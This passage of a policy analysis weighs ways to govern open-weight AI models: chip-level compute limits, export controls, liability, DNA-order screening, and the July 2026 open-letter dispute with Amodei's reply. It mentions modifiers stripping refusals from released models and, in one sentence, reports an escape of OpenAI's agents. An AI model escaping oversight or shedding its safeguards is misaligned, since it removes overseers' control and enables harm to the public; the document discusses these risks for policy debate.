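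Gomes would therefore move control into the chips. Under one proposal, called FlexHEG, a chip would produce a signed record of its work and limit how much computing it did for anyone who did not provide such records. Gomes lists this as a defence against people who remove a model's safeguards, but a limit on computing is poorly suited to that task. Even the s1 experiment, which added real ability to a model, took only about seven chip-hours, and removing refusals can take much less. A limit low enough to prevent either would also stop much ordinary work.

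The signed records could still help investigators after an attack. Limits on computing are more promising against someone who wants to run thousands of agents at once. Gomes acknowledges that existing chips lack these mechanisms, that checking records at scale would be difficult, and that the system would raise civil liberties questions.

### Export controls on weights and chips

Governments can control exports of a model's weights only until someone publishes them. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights. This was sensible, because a licence can't stop a foreigner from downloading a public file, but it left the releases that are hardest to reverse outside the rule. The Trump administration withdrew the rule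 in May 2025.

Export controls are hard to maintain, even on closed models, when users have alternatives. The US order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted less than three weeks. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, takes the reversal as a sign that the order was hard to sustain while other companies offered similar abilities. That is probably part of the explanation, though the government also obtained additional safeguards before lifting the controls.

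China may be planning a control that applies earlier. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse such as software that writes and alters malicious programs by itself. AsiaOne reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or other hosted services. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source technology would get simplified export licensing.

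If an unpublished model contained restricted technology, its developer might need a licence before releasing the weights, which would give officials a formal say in whether they are published. But simplified licensing could become routine approval, and it is unclear from the ministry's summary how a new release would be treated. Reuters had reported in July that officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

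Controls on chips work earlier still, by making it harder to train a strong model. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. A commentary on the legal site Lawfare argues the opposite, because the gap between the two countries narrowed over three years of controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that DeepSeek still produced a strong model cheaply through better use of memory and synthetic training data.

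These positions conflict less than they seem to. Chip controls may have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them from catching up, and nobody can observe how fast they would have moved without the controls. The controls also have gaps, such as remote access, in which a company uses chips in another country over the internet. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department has issued an interim rule on Chinese companies' use of remote access. Chip controls do almost nothing about modifiers, because they need so few chips.

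### Law on harmful use, and liability

Criminal law applies to attackers whichever model they used, and it burdens honest users least because it punishes harm rather than possession of a tool. But even when the police can find the attacker, they usually start investigating after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for stolen bank records, where a court can order compensation for part of the loss, but it makes criminal law a poor main defence against an engineered disease.

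Developers' own rules of use add little control. Chae and colleagues found that only 106 of the 500 models had an acceptable-use policy, and they give several reasons why courts might not enforce one. Someone who downloads a model may never have agreed to the policy, and American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. About 61% of the models came with permissive licences, which typically grant broad rights that conflict with limits on use. Most such licences are copyright licences, and it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights at all. Chae and colleagues want new licences written for open-weight models, which would remove the conflict, but the developer would still not know who had broken the terms.

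Civil liability can apply to companies that do not break the criminal law. Gomes suggests holding different parties liable for different harms, including businesses that deploy a modified model, platforms that host unverified deployments, and suppliers that help divert controlled chips. The risk of paying damages would make these businesses more careful. Gomes concedes that liability has little effect on non-commercial misuse.

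It is harder to decide whether the original developer should pay when a modifier causes harm. A developer that never has to pay has little financial reason to look for safeguards that survive modification. But if developers always had to pay, one attack could ruin a company that earned nothing from the download, and most companies would stop publishing their models. A court could instead ask whether the developer took reasonable precautions against changes it should have expected, such as the removal of refusals.

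Even then, a victim would have to show that this model made a difference. The ARTEX program worked with models from several companies, so a developer could argue that the attacker would have succeeded with another one. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and it has the same weakness when many models each add a little risk.

### Protecting the targets

Defenders don't need to know which model an attacker used, and ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks that the NCSC studied. But faster attackers make slow patching more dangerous. If attackers need ten days to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack, a hospital that takes 60 days to install the patch is exposed for 50 days, while a bank that takes seven days is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the hospital is exposed for 58 days and the bank for five.

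The bank could install security updates within a day, but rushed updates can break systems. Many hospitals also depend on old equipment whose makers no longer issue updates. This approach burdens every possible target, including those that gain nothing from AI.

For biological weapons, the nearest equivalent is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order for laboratories can compare each requested sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and check that the buyer has a good reason to want it. This could stop someone even if an unfiltered model had given them excellent instructions. It would also delay some legitimate research, since harmless work can involve similar sequences.

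Screening has the same weakness as tiered release, because a buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't check. A buyer could also split an order between companies or use a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. Governments can close some of these gaps by making screening compulsory and regulating the machines. These measures are easier to enforce than a rule about copying files because they apply to a physical product with known manufacturers.

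If screening fails, a biological attack is harder to counter in time than a cyberattack. Amodei argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. A software company can sometimes release a fix the same day. The case for stopping a dangerous release at the source is therefore stronger for biology than for hacking.

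### The open letter of July 2026

The dispute over restricting open weights became public after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a coalition led, according to Fortune (2026), by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August.

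Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, avoid depending on one supplier, and use cheap specialised models for everyday tasks. They want the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing, pay for shared data and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

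The letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But the signatories see closed models as risky too, because attackers can breach them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders don't notice. If a country relies on a few such models, each becomes a single point of failure. The signatories therefore consider the concentration of advanced AI in a few closed firms a danger in itself, while supporters of few-firm supervision think this concentration makes supervision possible.

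The shutdown of Fable 5 in June and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July support part of this. Better supervision might have prevented the escape, but it would not have made customers less dependent on one supplier.

The signatories' comparison with open-source software is less convincing. When somebody finds a flaw in an open-source program, its developers can repair it, and users who install the repair are safe from attackers who know about the flaw. With a dangerous model, the attacker is the user and has no reason to install a safer version, however many researchers helped to improve it.

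### Amodei's reply

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not address the danger, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

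Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret. Amodei's second fear is that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that models will behave in ways nobody intended. Amodei thinks open weights may be riskier in these cases because safeguards and monitoring are difficult and nobody can withdraw a released model.

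Amodei proposes tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation of American models, and mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China also has an interest in preventing them.

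The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested. Both reject a blanket ban on open weights, and both want targeted measures against unlawful copying of closed models, although the signatories stress that distillation is also a normal and useful technique. They disagree about the burden of proof before a release. The signatories prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants models tested for danger before anyone can download them.

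Amodei does not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails testing. The developer of a closed model could add a filter and try again. If the developer of an open-weight model can't remove the dangerous ability from the model, the only effective response may be to forbid publication. A testing rule could therefore amount to a ban on publishing the most dangerous models, even though it formally treats open and closed models alike. That may be the right result, but the signatories have reason to want the conditions for failure settled first.

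They also disagree about whether wide access favours attackers or defenders. The signatories cite cybersecurity, where defenders need models as strong as the attackers', and Hugging Face's investigation supports them. Amodei cites biology, where the defence could take years. Both may be right about their own field, in which case a supervisor should test and decide on each dangerous ability separately, as DeepSeek's short-lived policy did, instead of judging whether open weights are safe in general. Amodei's reply does not address the charge that dependence on a few closed firms is itself dangerous.

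**Commercial interests.** Both sides have a lot of money at stake. Among the letter's signatories, Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that run open models. Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers, Together AI and Fireworks AI host open models for customers, and Meta and Mistral publish weights. OpenAI and Google also signed, although they compete with open models. Both publish smaller open models, and the letter committed them to very little.

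Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout from the campaign. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and critics accused it of trying to protect that business. Amodei answered that protecting American companies from competition had never been the goal, and pointed to an essay from six months earlier that set out the same fears. His opposition to a ban on rivals' products counts against the accusation. But Anthropic would gain from fewer chips for Chinese developers and less distillation, and it could afford compulsory tests more easily than a small publisher. These interests don't show that either side's arguments are wrong, but they are a good reason for someone else to design and run the tests.

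### If only one country restricts open weights

Opponents of restriction also argue that a country acting alone would push its users towards models with less supervision. According to Gomes, if a government restricts access and offers no alternative, people turn to unauthorised tools and foreign suppliers. If it also subsidises access to monitored cloud services, more people stay where someone can audit their use. Gomes prefers a third policy, which is to allow wide distribution and supervise the chips instead.

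Users have alternatives to American open-weight models. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. A US rule that stopped only American companies from publishing weights would probably increase that share. Brookings published an argument that policies holding back American open-weight developers would be the greatest threat to the country's lead in AI. Sharma sees dependence on Chinese companies as another drawback, because they give away the weights and sell the services around them.

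Hedlin proposes that the US government help supply a better alternative by promising developers a total of tens of billions of dollars for open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Government agencies would favour secure American open models when they need to adapt a model or run it themselves, and developers of closed models could sell other American companies the right to train on their models' answers. The United States could also share new safeguards with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

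This would probably win over many businesses, which care about security and support. It would have less effect on attackers, who would not want a safer American model unless they could strip out its safeguards.

The argument about displacement has a similar limit. The people who switch models when a country restricts open weights are mostly legitimate users, such as a design firm that moves from an American model to a Chinese one. The firm may become more dependent on a foreign supplier or inherit a hidden fault, but switching does not turn it into an attacker. Attackers can already use any model in the world, so a national restriction does little to stop them while a comparable foreign model is available, and it mainly burdens everyone else. If the domestic model is the only one with a particular dangerous ability, the restriction delays attackers until a foreign publisher releases a model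 that has it too.
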